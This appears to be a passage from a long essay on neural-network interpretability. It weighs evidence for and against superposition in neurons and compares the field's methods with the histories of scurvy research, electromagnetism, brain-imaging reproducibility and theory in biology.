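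The value of such a unification depends on what it still predicts, since almost any two procedures fit the same description if it is loose enough. "The network combines several partial clues" describes both the Clock and the Pizza, but it doesn't predict whether a network with p = 113 will be less confident about 1 + 57 than about 1 + 2. The formula for the Pizza does predict this for a given frequency.

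Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) ran a stricter test on a related task, combining permutations of five objects, for which earlier researchers had proposed two conflicting explanations. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, they used their own explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for each of many separately trained networks. The proofs guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, while the earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee. This is an unusually good measure of transfer because it shows what share of networks the explanation covers. However, the other 55% lack that guarantee, and the task is far simpler than anything a language model does.

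### How superposition became the standard view

Superposition is a much broader claim than any of these. It began with a few examples from one image model, but researchers have since applied it to neural networks in general.

In 2019, Chris Olah and Nick Cammarata traced a circuit in InceptionV1, an image classifier built by Google researchers in 2014. One layer contained a clear car detector. In the next layer, the car signal seemed to spread into a group of neurons that mostly responded to dogs. Olah and Cammarata concluded that the network was storing "car" as a combination of dog neurons, for later neurons to decode, and published the circuit in the 2020 essay *Zoom In*. According to Cammarata, it was the only such circuit either of them showed. Together with a well-known neuron that responded to both cat faces and car fronts, it persuaded much of the field that networks use the same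 neurons to represent unrelated things.

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic showed that a network can benefit from representing more features than it has dimensions. They trained tiny networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then restore it. With five features and two dimensions, a network can represent the features as five arrows pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Each arrow overlaps with its neighbours, so activating one feature also produces a weaker signal for two others. The network removes these false signals by subtracting a constant and then applying ReLU, which sets negative values to zero.

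Suppose each arrow has length 1.2 and the constant is 0.45. If only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, the five signals before subtraction are about 1.45, 0.45, −1.17, −1.17 and 0.45. After subtraction and ReLU they are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, which matches the input. But if features 1 and 3 are both active, the network outputs 0 for each of them and 0.45 for feature 2, which isn't active. Superposition therefore works well only if features rarely occur together. If each of the five is independently active 1% of the time, two or more are active together on about 2% of the inputs that activate any. When features were active much of the time, the toy networks stopped packing them together and represented only the most important ones.

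This gave researchers a reason to build SAEs. If neurons unavoidably mix features, studying them one at a time won't work, and a second network has to separate the features first. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used an SAE to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. The model's neurons seemed far less interpretable. On a scale from 0 to 14, the median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reported that SAEs could also split some of the mixed neurons in the original image model, and that they revealed curve detectors researchers had not found among its neurons.

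However, mixed neurons, such as one that fires for both cats and cars, don't by themselves show that a network uses superposition. A network with two neurons could store one feature as the sum of their activities and another as the difference. Both neurons would then respond to both features, even though the network has as many neurons as features and isn't compressing anything. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this as one of three alternatives to superposition. The other two are that the network represents features nonlinearly, or that it composes its representations without having separate features at all.

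### Cammarata's re-examination

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata re-examined the early examples and concluded that both had been misread. In the car-and-dog circuit, Cammarata found no later neuron that reads the supposed combination, so nothing decodes the hidden car. The Chinese technology journalist 高 (2026) summarises the new interpretations in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*. The "dog" neurons detect objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides, such as dogs in many photos and cars seen from the front. The cat-and-car neuron responds to V shapes, including foxes' faces and jets of water, and round shapes suppress it.

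Cammarata attributes the older interpretation largely to the tools. Researchers used to generate the picture that activated a neuron most strongly, and because InceptionV1's training set contains so many dogs, these pictures tended to resemble dogs. But the more important evidence is that no later neuron uses the combination. Superposition implies that something uses the stored feature, whereas a V shape and a cat's face are only two descriptions of what activates a neuron.

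Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1. The original network's last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. With architectural improvements that researchers had since developed for other reasons, and with no change in model size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. This held across a 300-fold range of model sizes. Smaller networks had coarser neurons, such as one for all cars, and larger ones had separate neurons for many kinds of car. The result shows that a network of this size can learn this task with neurons that are easy to interpret. It doesn't show why the original's neurons were hard to interpret, because the retrained model is a different network. To investigate that, Cammarata also retrained the original architecture and followed its least interpretable neurons, which seemed to expand step by step into neighbouring concepts.

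Another experiment challenged superposition more strongly. As 高 describes it, Cammarata cut an early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. If networks pack unrelated features into the same neurons when they run out of room, these 10 neurons should each have responded to a mix of unrelated features. Instead, each detected a broader but still recognisable kind of feature, such as curves and loops at any angle. This result is less decisive than it seems, because curves and edges appear in nearly every photograph, and the toy networks of 2022 did not superimpose features that were active most of the time. Shrinking a layer that represents rare features, such as individual facts in a language model, would be a harder test.

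Cammarata's alternative explanation for mixed neurons is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect related things during training. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The weakness of this idea is that an imaginative person can connect almost any two concepts in three or four steps. Researchers can test it by examining saved copies of a model from different stages of training, because the intermediate steps should appear in order. Cammarata writes that they do in every case examined so far.

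### The 90% estimate

In Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters, a neuron can have positive or negative activations. In the essay, Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "pole". In preliminary audits, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% had two related jobs, and about 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, researchers on a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by their most generous measure.

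Cammarata attaches several caveats to the 90%:

- The share depends on how many weak activations one counts. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with Trump.
- It depends on what counts as one thing, for instance whether similar idioms in two languages are one job or two.
- Researchers can define a strong activation by its rank among all activations or by its size relative to the maximum, and these choices give different results.
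- The auditing tool makes mistakes. It credited a neuron for the *Titanic* with unrelated jobs because it looked only at the preceding text, when the neuron was often predicting that the next word would be "boat".

Cammarata puts the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures closer to 97% when counting only strong activations, but this estimate comes from small samples. Early reviewers had asked for a number, and Cammarata advises readers to treat it as a rough indication, so it shouldn't be used as a measurement in a safety argument. It also can't be compared directly with the 1.7% from 2023, because the model, the tools and the standard for success were all different.

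A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives firmer evidence about a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a component called a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons, called experts. When the researchers removed the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations on every pass, the model's loss (its prediction error) rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single mode (one kind of computation) or one mode that mattered far more than the rest.

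Tigges, Kowal and colleagues also had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions. Given a neuron's description, a model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers removed a neuron and substituted activations simulated from its description, they recovered 73% of the damage that a simulation could have repaired. They could also write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, meaning that they have several unrelated functions.

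The 95% is the weakest of these results. Most random text has nothing to do with a given neuron, so even a vague description would do well. Passages about Utah would be a better test of a description of a Colorado neuron. The simulation is harder to pass, because someone has to predict from the description how strongly the neuron fires on each token.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits made of neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of SAE features. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output instead of what activates them. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and it promotes the word "John" in both cases. In their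 samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% of cases or fewer.

That last figure is limited evidence against superposition, which also predicts that clashes will be rare. Packing unrelated features together only helps if they seldom occur at once, so a neuron could serve two unrelated functions and almost never perform both on the same token. The "John" example is better evidence against superposition, because there the apparently unrelated inputs have the same effect.

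### The case for superposition

One argument for superposition is that language models seem to know more facts than they have neurons, so each fact can't have its own neuron. But facts could still share neurons for a good reason. The "John" neuron helps with at least two facts, and neurons for first names, professions and places could together help with a very large number. Shone and Dunlap found that facts are spread over many neurons, which generally represent concepts related to the fact.

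The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, which examines a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. Each token can influence the score of every possible next token, which makes about 16.8 million direct connections. These connections pass through a residual stream with only 256 dimensions, so the model can't set them all independently. If the superposition hypothesis is right, some connections should be side effects of others.

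The researchers measured each connection's effect by removing it and checking whether the model's predictions improved or got worse. When the model completes "ACETYLCHOLINE", the final "E" has to follow the token "IN". But the strongest direct connection from "IN" promotes "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this connection affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. Such a connection is hard to explain except as a by-product of compression. The example also avoids the dispute about SAEs because it involves only tokens, which are given in advance.

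Removing the least effective 70% of connections across the whole model, including those to and from learned features, raised prediction error by only 0.01 nats. But the helpful connections still appeared to outnumber the parameters, so the model had apparently fitted in more of them than it could have stored separately.

This is good evidence for superposition in the residual stream of one small network. It is much weaker evidence about neurons, because the researchers started from the view that neurons tend to be mixtures and replaced them with learned features. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects compression like that of superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons of the MLP layers, which sit between the attention layers. Linsefors argues that the residual stream needs compression much more, and that superposition everywhere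 would create so much interference that correcting the errors would probably use up more than the compression saved. Linsefors also points to a method that splits a model's parameters into components, which found fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons.

If Linsefors is right, Cammarata and the Anthropic researchers can both be right about what they measured. Interference could affect a probe or steering vector in the residual stream while the neurons that write to the stream remain readable. Toy models may also have made superposition among neurons look easier than it is. One well-known toy model appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces the model's advantage to unintended mixing of inputs in the training targets. The advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the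 mixing.

Some specialists doubt that the new work changes much. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the post little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Hilton could be right even if neurons are readable, just as someone can know every word on a page and not follow the argument.

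### Other texts and other models

Whether a neuron looks clean also depends on the text used to examine it. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that neurons in BERT seemed to stand for one concept in one dataset and a different concept in another. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) applies this objection to both Goodfire studies. Interpretability is largely meant to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so descriptions that work on ordinary text may fail where people need them most. To check for this, testingthewaters proposes tests on random gibberish, patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, tokens known to cause odd behaviour, system prompts and attempts to bypass safety training.

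Measuring the average loss can't rule out this objection. Suppose one passage in 100,000 is an attempt to bypass safety training, and removing weak activations doubles the loss on such passages. The average loss would rise by only 0.001%, far less than the 2.9% that Tigges, Kowal and colleagues accepted. They could therefore have removed the activations that matter most to a safety team.

Architecture also matters. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee compared neurons in mixture-of-experts models with neurons in dense models, which use all their neurons on every token. The experts' neurons were consistently less polysemantic, and the gap widened when the router chose a smaller share of the experts. Goodfire's detailed figures come from a mixture-of-experts model, so they may overstate how interpretable neurons are in general, although Cammarata reports roughly similar results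 for both types of model.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested directly whether the sparsity result carries over. This study covered 23 open models, 17 of them dense, with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers found how many neurons they had to keep on each token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons grew twentyfold because larger models have so many more.

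| Dense model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Whether sparsity transfers to larger models depends on whether one means the percentage of neurons needed or their number. The percentage falls with size, which supports Goodfire. But the number matters for explaining a single prediction, and 286,000 neurons are still a lot to read, even if each one is readable. Dense models also needed a much larger share than the 7.8% in the Goodfire study, partly because the neurons were counted differently. Goodfire left one always-active expert untouched, and when inneratom-ai included it, the same model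 kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule.

The router may also cause some of the selectivity that Goodfire attributes to the neurons. If it sends an expert only tokens of a certain kind, that expert's neurons will look selective whatever they do. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not yet tried this on the model that Goodfire studied, whose router depends much less on what the token is.

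### What each side would have to show

For Cammarata's view to support decisions about other models, descriptions of neurons would have to predict their activity, including weak activations, on unusual and hostile text. Other researchers would have to define "one main job" before examining the neurons, then find a similar share of neurons with one main job in models they had not used to develop their tools. They would also need a null model. For example, raters could judge a mix of real neurons and fake ones, each fake assembled from the top examples of two unrelated real neurons. If raters often found a single job for the fakes too, the 90% estimate would reflect people's skill at inventing explanations more than the properties of Qwen3-32B. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study of the estimate.

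Defenders of superposition among neurons would have to find the kind of circuit that the car-and-dog example seemed to show. Cammarata knows of no second published case. In such a circuit, a feature would be spread over neurons whose main functions are unrelated to it, and a later part of the network would use the combination. Patching the combination should change the behaviour that depends on the feature, but patching any single neuron should not. The pentagon example suggests a more specific test. Features in superposition should interfere when they occur together, so researchers could activate two at once and check whether the network acts as if a third, absent feature were present.

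## How did other sciences come to rely on experimental results?

Interpretability researchers still disagree about whether neurons are a good unit for describing a network. People in other fields have often had to use experimental results before questions this basic were settled. Some of those results held up, and others failed in ways that nobody understood for decades.

### Scurvy

People get scurvy when their diet contains too little vitamin C. Their gums swell and bleed, their wounds stop healing, and eventually they die. Commodore George Anson left England in 1740 with 1,854 men to sail round the world. Only 188 came back with him, and scurvy killed most of the rest, according to *A brief history of vitamin C and its deficiency, scurvy* (Hemilä, 2022).

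Some sailors already knew that citrus fruit helped against scurvy. Chick's *Early Investigations of Scurvy and the Antiscorbutic Vitamin* describes four ships that left England in 1600 to establish the East India Company. Scurvy killed 105 men on three of the ships, while the crew of the fourth drank preserved lemon juice every day and stayed healthy.

In May 1747, James Lind, a surgeon on the warship *Salisbury*, compared six treatments for scurvy. He chose twelve sailors whose cases were as similar as possible, housed them together and gave them the same basic diet. He gave each pair of men a different treatment: cider, dilute sulphuric acid, vinegar, sea water, a paste of garlic and mustard seed, or fruit (two oranges and a lemon a day). The fruit ran out after six days, but by then one of the men who ate it was fit for duty. The other recovered well enough to nurse the rest.

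Lind gave each treatment to only two men, which is very few, but the men shared quarters and a diet, which ruled out some other explanations for the difference. *Who was James Lind, and what exactly did he achieve?* (Milne, 2012) reports that some historians suspect Lind made up the trial, because the patients don't appear on the ship's sick list. Whether or not he did, later experience confirmed the result.

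Lind didn't know why the fruit worked, and he wrongly thought damp air was the main cause of scurvy. The physician Bachstrom had argued in 1734 that the disease came solely from a lack of fresh vegetable food, but Lind rejected this, partly because many Scottish Highlanders went without greens for months and stayed well. Milne finds no clear statement by Lind that citrus juice cures scurvy. Lind also devised a concentrated juice that would keep at sea, but a later study found practically no vitamin C in it. Heating destroys much of the vitamin, according to the James Lind Library.

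Captain James Cook lost nobody to scurvy on a three-year voyage that began in 1772. But he had used fresh vegetables, sauerkraut, malt and several other remedies together, so nobody could tell from the voyage which ones worked. Malt remained a respectable treatment, partly because the president of the Royal Society favoured it.

The British navy finally began issuing lemon juice in 1795. Its main hospital had admitted 1,457 scurvy patients in 1780, but admitted only two between 1806 and 1810. By then the practical evidence for lemon juice was about as strong as such evidence can be.

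Around 1860, the navy replaced Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes. People called both juices "lime juice", so the change didn't seem important. In 1875, an Arctic expedition with plenty of lime juice suffered badly from scurvy within months, although an expedition in 1850 had stayed fairly free of it for two years. The difference went unexplained, despite an official inquiry, until around 1918, when a researcher searching naval records found that the earlier ships had carried lemon juice. Chick's group tested both fruits on animals and found that fresh lime juice was about a quarter as potent as lemon juice. They could detect no benefit from the navy's preserved lime juice.

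A useless ration could also go unnoticed for a long time. *The relative content of antiscorbutic principle in limes and lemons* (1918) points out that scurvy can take four to eight months to appear on a bad diet. Worthless juice would therefore have seemed to work on any shorter voyage.

After lime juice failed to prevent scurvy, many people doubted that the disease had anything to do with a lack of fruit. One rival theory blamed tainted meat. On an expedition in the 1890s, men who ate fresh bear meat and carried no lime juice stayed healthy, while a crew living on canned and salted meat got scurvy despite a daily ration of juice. This seemed to support the tainted-meat theory, but the deficiency theory predicts the same result because fresh meat contains some vitamin C. The organisers of the British Antarctic expeditions of 1901 and 1910 relied on the tainted-meat theory when they chose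 provisions. Chick had little doubt that Captain Scott and his companions had scurvy when they died.

Progress came in 1907, when the Norwegian researchers Holst and Frölich reported that guinea pigs fed only on cereals developed a disease like scurvy. Their choice of animal was lucky, because guinea pigs are among the few mammals that can't make their own vitamin C. Researchers could now measure how much of each food an animal needed for protection, such as about 1.5 grams of raw cabbage or about 20 millilitres of carrot juice a day. But the new experiments could also mislead. In 1917, McCollum, a leading American nutrition scientist, concluded from guinea pigs that constipation caused scurvy and that orange juice helped because it was a laxative.

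Albert Szent-Györgyi isolated a substance from adrenal glands and citrus fruit in 1928, and in 1932 he showed that this substance, vitamin C, cured scurvy in guinea pigs. Too little vitamin C could now explain why the limes, Lind's concentrate and several other remedies had failed. Dried herbs had been useless to an Austrian army in the early eighteenth century, and experiments showed that cabbage lost over 93% of its protective value when dried and stored for a few weeks. Babies had begun to get scurvy in the late nineteenth century, and the problem grew as people became better at sterilising milk with heat.

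Citrus juice became a dependable remedy for scurvy once people knew that its active substance was vitamin C, because they could then check whether a new source or preservation method would still work. They didn't need to know everything the vitamin does in the body. Hemilä argues that biochemistry textbooks still oversimplify the vitamin's role by attributing scurvy only to faulty collagen, the protein that holds tissue together.

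### Electricity before and after Maxwell

In 1820, Hans Christian Ørsted reported that an electric current affects a magnet. André-Marie Ampère and Michael Faraday developed incompatible theories to explain the discovery. Much of their early work was what Steinle (1997), in *Entering New Fields*, calls exploratory experimentation. Researchers do this when they have no theory to test and sometimes lack even suitable concepts for describing what they see.

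Exploratory experiments can still be systematic. In Steinle's account, as Elliott (2007) describes it in *Varieties of Exploratory Experimentation in Nanotoxicology*, researchers vary the conditions one after another, look for "if-then" rules, revise their concepts when the rules don't fit, and try to reduce the set-up to what the effect requires. For example, when Faraday discovered induction in 1831, he found that a current flowed in a coil of wire while he moved a magnet in or out of it, and stopped when he held the magnet still. He described such results with a new concept, lines of force that fill the space around a magnet.

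The philosopher Ian Hacking argued in the 1980s that experimental work develops independently of theory. Researchers can learn to produce an effect reliably and keep using it while theories about it change. Ampère and Faraday, for instance, could both make a current move a magnet, although they disagreed about what was happening. Hacking also thought the best reason to believe in something unobservable, such as an electron, is that we can use it to produce other effects.

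Thomas Kuhn put more weight on shared theory. He argued that researchers in a mature field work within a paradigm, a set of commitments that determines which problems and solutions count as legitimate. Before a field has a paradigm, researchers can't agree on which facts matter, and each school tends to start over. Kuhn's example was the study of electricity in the early eighteenth century. Hacking and Kuhn can both be right, because a single effect can be dependable before researchers have a framework that connects it to others.

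Engineers built large telegraph networks in the 1840s, before anyone had a full theory of how the telegraph worked. When they laid long cables underground and under the sea, sharp signals came out blurred and late at the other end. According to Hunt, in *The Bottom Line*, British scientists' efforts to understand this delay did much to drive the development of electromagnetic field theory.

In 1855, the physicist William Thomson theorized that a signal spreads along a cable by diffusion, much as heat spreads along a metal bar. If each kilometre of cable has resistance r and capacitance c (its capacity to store charge), a cable of length L has total resistance rL and total capacitance cL. The delay is proportional to their product, rcL². A cable 30 times as long should therefore have 900 times the delay, which made a transatlantic cable less likely to be profitable.

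Wildman Whitehouse, a surgeon who had taken up electrical experiments, announced that his own tests contradicted this "law of squares", which he called "a fiction of the schools". Europhysics News (2004) recounts that the promoters of the Atlantic cable were delighted and in 1856 put him in charge of its electrical arrangements. He later conceded that the law was valid "as theory". The cable failed within weeks of its completion in 1858, but the failure was a poor test of the law because the cable was badly made and Whitehouse had used very high voltages on it.

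Thomson's theory had limits too. In papers published from 1874, Oliver Heaviside added two effects it left out, current leakage and self-induction (the tendency of a circuit to resist changes in its current). Physics Today's *Oliver Heaviside* explains that, with these effects included, signals could travel as oscillating waves instead of simply diffusing, depending on the cable's properties. The fuller theory also showed that the law of squares can be trusted when resistance and capacitance outweigh the other effects, as they do on long cables.

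The cable industry also needed standard units, because engineers couldn't compare cables without an agreed way to measure resistance. James Clerk Maxwell served on the committee that set the standards. Not Even Past's *To Rule the Waves* argues that this work led Maxwell to express his theory of the electromagnetic field in terms of measurable quantities.

The philosopher Hasok Chang describes a similar exchange between instruments and theory in the history of temperature measurement. Early thermometer makers assumed that mercury expands evenly as it warms, but couldn't check this without a reliable thermometer. They began with rough instruments that agreed with one another fairly well, used them to develop a theory of heat, and then used the theory to correct the instruments. This process, which Chang calls epistemic iteration, requires a starting point that is useful but not necessarily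 correct.

Maxwell's theory predicted electromagnetic waves, which experience with telegraphs would not have suggested. Faraday had shown that a changing magnetic field produces an electric field. Maxwell added the reverse, that a changing electric field produces a magnetic one. The two fields can therefore keep regenerating each other, so a disturbance can travel through empty space as a wave. The equations give its speed as 1/√(με), where μ and ε are constants that describe the strength of magnetic and electric effects. Electrical measurements from the 1850s implied a speed of about 311,000 kilometres per second. Maxwell compared this with a measured speed of light of about 315,000 kilometres per second and concluded that light was such a wave.

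Few people were convinced by Maxwell's theory at first. According to Rautio's *Summary of Twenty-Three Years* (2016), Maxwell published the equations in 1865, but only three researchers gave his later treatise serious attention. One was Heaviside, who reduced the theory to the four equations physicists now use. In 1887 and 1888, Heinrich Hertz produced and detected electromagnetic waves in a laboratory and showed that they could be focused, refracted and polarised, like light.

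Hertz's results did not completely match Maxwell's theory, which implied that the waves should travel at the same speed in air and along wires. His data suggested that they didn't. *What Heinrich Hertz discovered about electric waves in 1887–1888* (Buchwald, Yeang and colleagues, 2021) attributes much of the discrepancy to the difficulty of using and interpreting new equipment. Later experiments supported Maxwell. Other physicists had accepted the waves before anyone resolved the discrepancy, and this was reasonable because the waves behaved like light in many separate ways.

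### Seventy analyses of the same brain scans

Brain-imaging researchers have no equivalent of Maxwell's equations from which to calculate what a scan should show. They have tried to make their findings more dependable mainly by improving their methods. After the dead salmon study, one of the clearest signs that this was necessary came in 2020 from *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, for which Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues asked 70 independent teams to analyse the same data.

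The data came from brain scans of 108 people, taken while they considered gambles that could win or lose money. The teams tested nine hypotheses that the organisers had fixed in advance. Each was a yes-or-no question about whether activity in a certain brain region was significantly related to some feature of the task, such as the size of a possible loss. No two teams analysed the data in exactly the same way.

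*The Failure of Blobology* lists how many of the 70 teams answered yes for each hypothesis. For one hypothesis, 59 teams (84.3%) said yes. For each of three others, only four teams (5.7%) did, so the teams largely agreed that there was no significant effect in those three cases. The remaining five hypotheses fell in between. On one of them, 26 teams said yes and 44 said no. Two teams picked at random would have a 47% chance of disagreeing on that hypothesis, close to the chance of about 50% if every team had tossed a coin.

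The yes-or-no format exaggerates the disagreement somewhat, because two teams can find almost the same pattern of activity and still fall on opposite sides of a significance threshold. But someone who read only one team's paper on that hypothesis would not have learned that other reasonable analyses gave the opposite answer.

Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues recommend that researchers share their full analysis procedures and report several analyses of the same data. Their own dataset, described in *fMRI data of mixed gambles*, follows some of the field's newer practices. It is publicly available in a standard file format, along with a version that has already gone through a common set of preparation steps. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* develops ways to combine many analyses of one dataset into a single result. This requires special methods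 because the analyses share the same noise, so 70 of them are much weaker evidence than 70 separate experiments.

After many of their published results failed to replicate, psychologists began to use larger samples and preregister their studies. They also began to use registered reports, in which a journal decides whether to accept a study before anyone knows the results.

A later project collected 38 separate analyses of data from fNIRS, which measures brain activity by shining near-infrared light through the scalp. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* reports that at least 80% of the teams agreed on five of seven hypotheses about the participants as a group. Teams tended to agree more on hypotheses that earlier research strongly supported. This may be because large, real effects appear despite differences in analysis, but teams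 may also have chosen analyses that gave the answer they expected.

Better methods can't settle what a result means. Many brain regions are active in several kinds of task, so activity in a region doesn't show which mental process a person is using, even if all 70 teams agree that the activity is there. To identify the process, researchers need to know what the region contributes to each task.

### Whether biology needs more theory

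Biologists disagree about how much theory their field needs. *The power of theory in the life sciences* (Fine, Creeggan and colleagues, 2026) argues that biology needs more. Biologists can now measure cells in great detail, and machine-learning models can predict how cells will respond to some changes. But a model can predict correctly by using statistical patterns that don't reflect the underlying biology. There are also far more possible cell states than anyone could test, so researchers need principles for choosing which experiments are worth doing.

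Theory has helped biology advance. Charles Darwin unified many known facts with the idea of natural selection. In the 1940s, Erwin Schrödinger proposed that genes were stored in an irregular crystal that carried a code. He had no new data, but he influenced some of the physicists who went on to study heredity. According to *On the Role of Theory in Biology* (Aghayeva, 2026), biologists proposed genes, enzymes and ion channels long before experiments revealed them.

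These examples are persuasive but selective. Aghayeva also describes the theory of spontaneous generation, which held that maggots and frogs could form from mud or rotting meat. It lasted from Aristotle until Pasteur's experiments in the 1860s. Lind's theory that damp air caused scurvy and McCollum's theory that constipation did also led them away from the right answer.

One alternative view is that biologists mostly need good descriptions of particular mechanisms and good ways of finding them. Elliott reports that the philosopher Ken Waters argues that systematic methods of investigation did much to organise classical genetics, while others had thought one or more central theories organised it. Another philosopher, Richard Burian, thinks exploratory experiments may be especially important in molecular biology because living things regulate themselves through systems that arose by historical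 accident. If so, biologists can't use general principles to work out how a given system operates and have to study it by experiment. Fine and colleagues acknowledge part of this objection, citing a modelling study by Dubova and colleagues which suggests that scientists who choose experiments to test their current theories can miss unexpected patterns.

In Elliott's own subject, the toxicity of tiny particles, researchers have made progress without a grand theory. Toxicologists had usually found that harm was roughly proportional to the mass of a substance, whatever the size of its particles. With particles under 100 nanometres across, a smaller mass could do as much harm or more if its total surface area was larger. Mass was no longer a good guide at this scale, much as the name "lime juice" was no longer a good guide after the fruit changed. Researchers responded by measuring many properties,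 including shape, charge and surface chemistry, to find out which best predict harm.

People seem to need more theory the further they want to go beyond what they have tested. The navy had to know which substance prevented scurvy and how to test for it before it could choose between lemons and limes, while Maxwell needed equations to predict radio waves. I therefore expect mechanisms to be enough for many practical decisions in biology, but not for predicting how a cell will behave under conditions unlike any in the data.

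### Comparing these histories with interpretability

Much of interpretability resembles electrical research in the 1820s. Researchers vary inputs and internal activity, look for rules about what happens, and invent concepts such as superposition to describe the results. They have no shared framework in Kuhn's sense, since they still dispute whether to describe a network in terms of neurons or learned features. But they can reliably produce some effects, as Hacking would have expected.

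Hacking's other idea, that using something to produce effects is good evidence that it exists, is harder to apply to networks. Makelov and colleagues changed GPT-2's output by patching a dormant pathway, but this was poor evidence that the model normally used that pathway.

Interpretability also resembles brain imaging in that results can depend heavily on choices in the analysis. When Miller and colleagues made small changes to how they measured the faithfulness of the indirect-object circuit, its score changed a great deal. Interpretability researchers could fairly easily organise a version of the 70-team study by giving teams the same network and the same yes-or-no questions about its mechanisms. Unlike brain researchers, they could also include a network compiled from a known program to check some of the answers.

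Interpretability researchers have other advantages over Lind, who had only twelve patients and enough fruit for six days in his scurvy trial. They can record every activation, run the same input again with one change, and copy the network exactly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that they can also easily build null models.

Another difference makes interpretability harder. Scurvy results from the lack of a single nutrient, so restoring that nutrient cures the disease and removing it brings the disease back. Removing part of a network may not produce such a clear result, because other parts can compensate, as the backup name movers did.

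Networks also change much faster than anything in these histories. Guinea pigs needed vitamin C in both 1907 and 1932, and electromagnetic waves travelled at the same speed for Maxwell and Hertz, so researchers could correct earlier work by studying the same thing again. But a company may replace its model within months. If its engineers keep using a monitor built for the old model because the new one has a similar name and design, they are in much the same position as the navy in 1860, and they need a quick test of whether the new model still has the part that mattered.

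## What takes the place of governing laws in neural networks?

A governing law is a regularity of wide scope that describes how a system must behave and supports predictions about cases nobody has observed. Maxwell's equations, for example, held for radio waves that nobody had yet produced, whereas the navy's experience with lemons against scurvy didn't hold for limes. Researchers have no such laws for what trained networks contain. Biologists may have none either, and philosophers have spent decades working out how biologists explain things without them.

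### Explaining with laws

Hempel (1962), in *Deductive Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, describes what philosophers call the covering-law model. A deductive explanation derives what it explains from general laws and particular facts, and a prediction has the same structure. For example, an engineer could use Thomson's law of squares and the delay on a short telegraph cable to deduce the delay on a longer one of the same kind. The same deduction would predict the delay before anyone laid the longer cable and explain it afterwards.

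A generalisation can be true without being a law. *The Evolutionary Contingency Thesis* (Beatty, 1995) repeats a standard illustration. Presumably no solid sphere of gold is 100 metres across, and no solid sphere of enriched uranium is either. The uranium sphere is impossible because it would far exceed the critical mass, the amount that sets off a nuclear chain reaction. The gold sphere is possible, but nobody has made one. So only the statement about uranium has a claim to be a law, or at least an instance of one.

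A neural network's output has something close to a covering-law explanation, because it follows by arithmetic from the network's equations, parameters and input. Anyone who runs the model carries out this deduction, but it takes billions of steps and doesn't help much to explain why the model classified a harsh review as positive. Hempel might have objected that the equations of one network aren't a general law. The equations shared by all transformers are more general, but they explain even less about this classification.

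### Explaining with mechanisms

Many biological explanations describe a mechanism instead. *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) describes mechanisms in terms of entities and activities, as Williams and colleagues do, and requires them to produce regular changes from start to finish. When one nerve cell signals to another, for example, it releases molecules that diffuse across a narrow gap, bind to receptors on the second cell and change its voltage. The description explains the signal because each step produces the next. If biologists write a mechanism as A → B → C but can't name the activity that one of the arrows stands for, their explanation is incomplete at that step.

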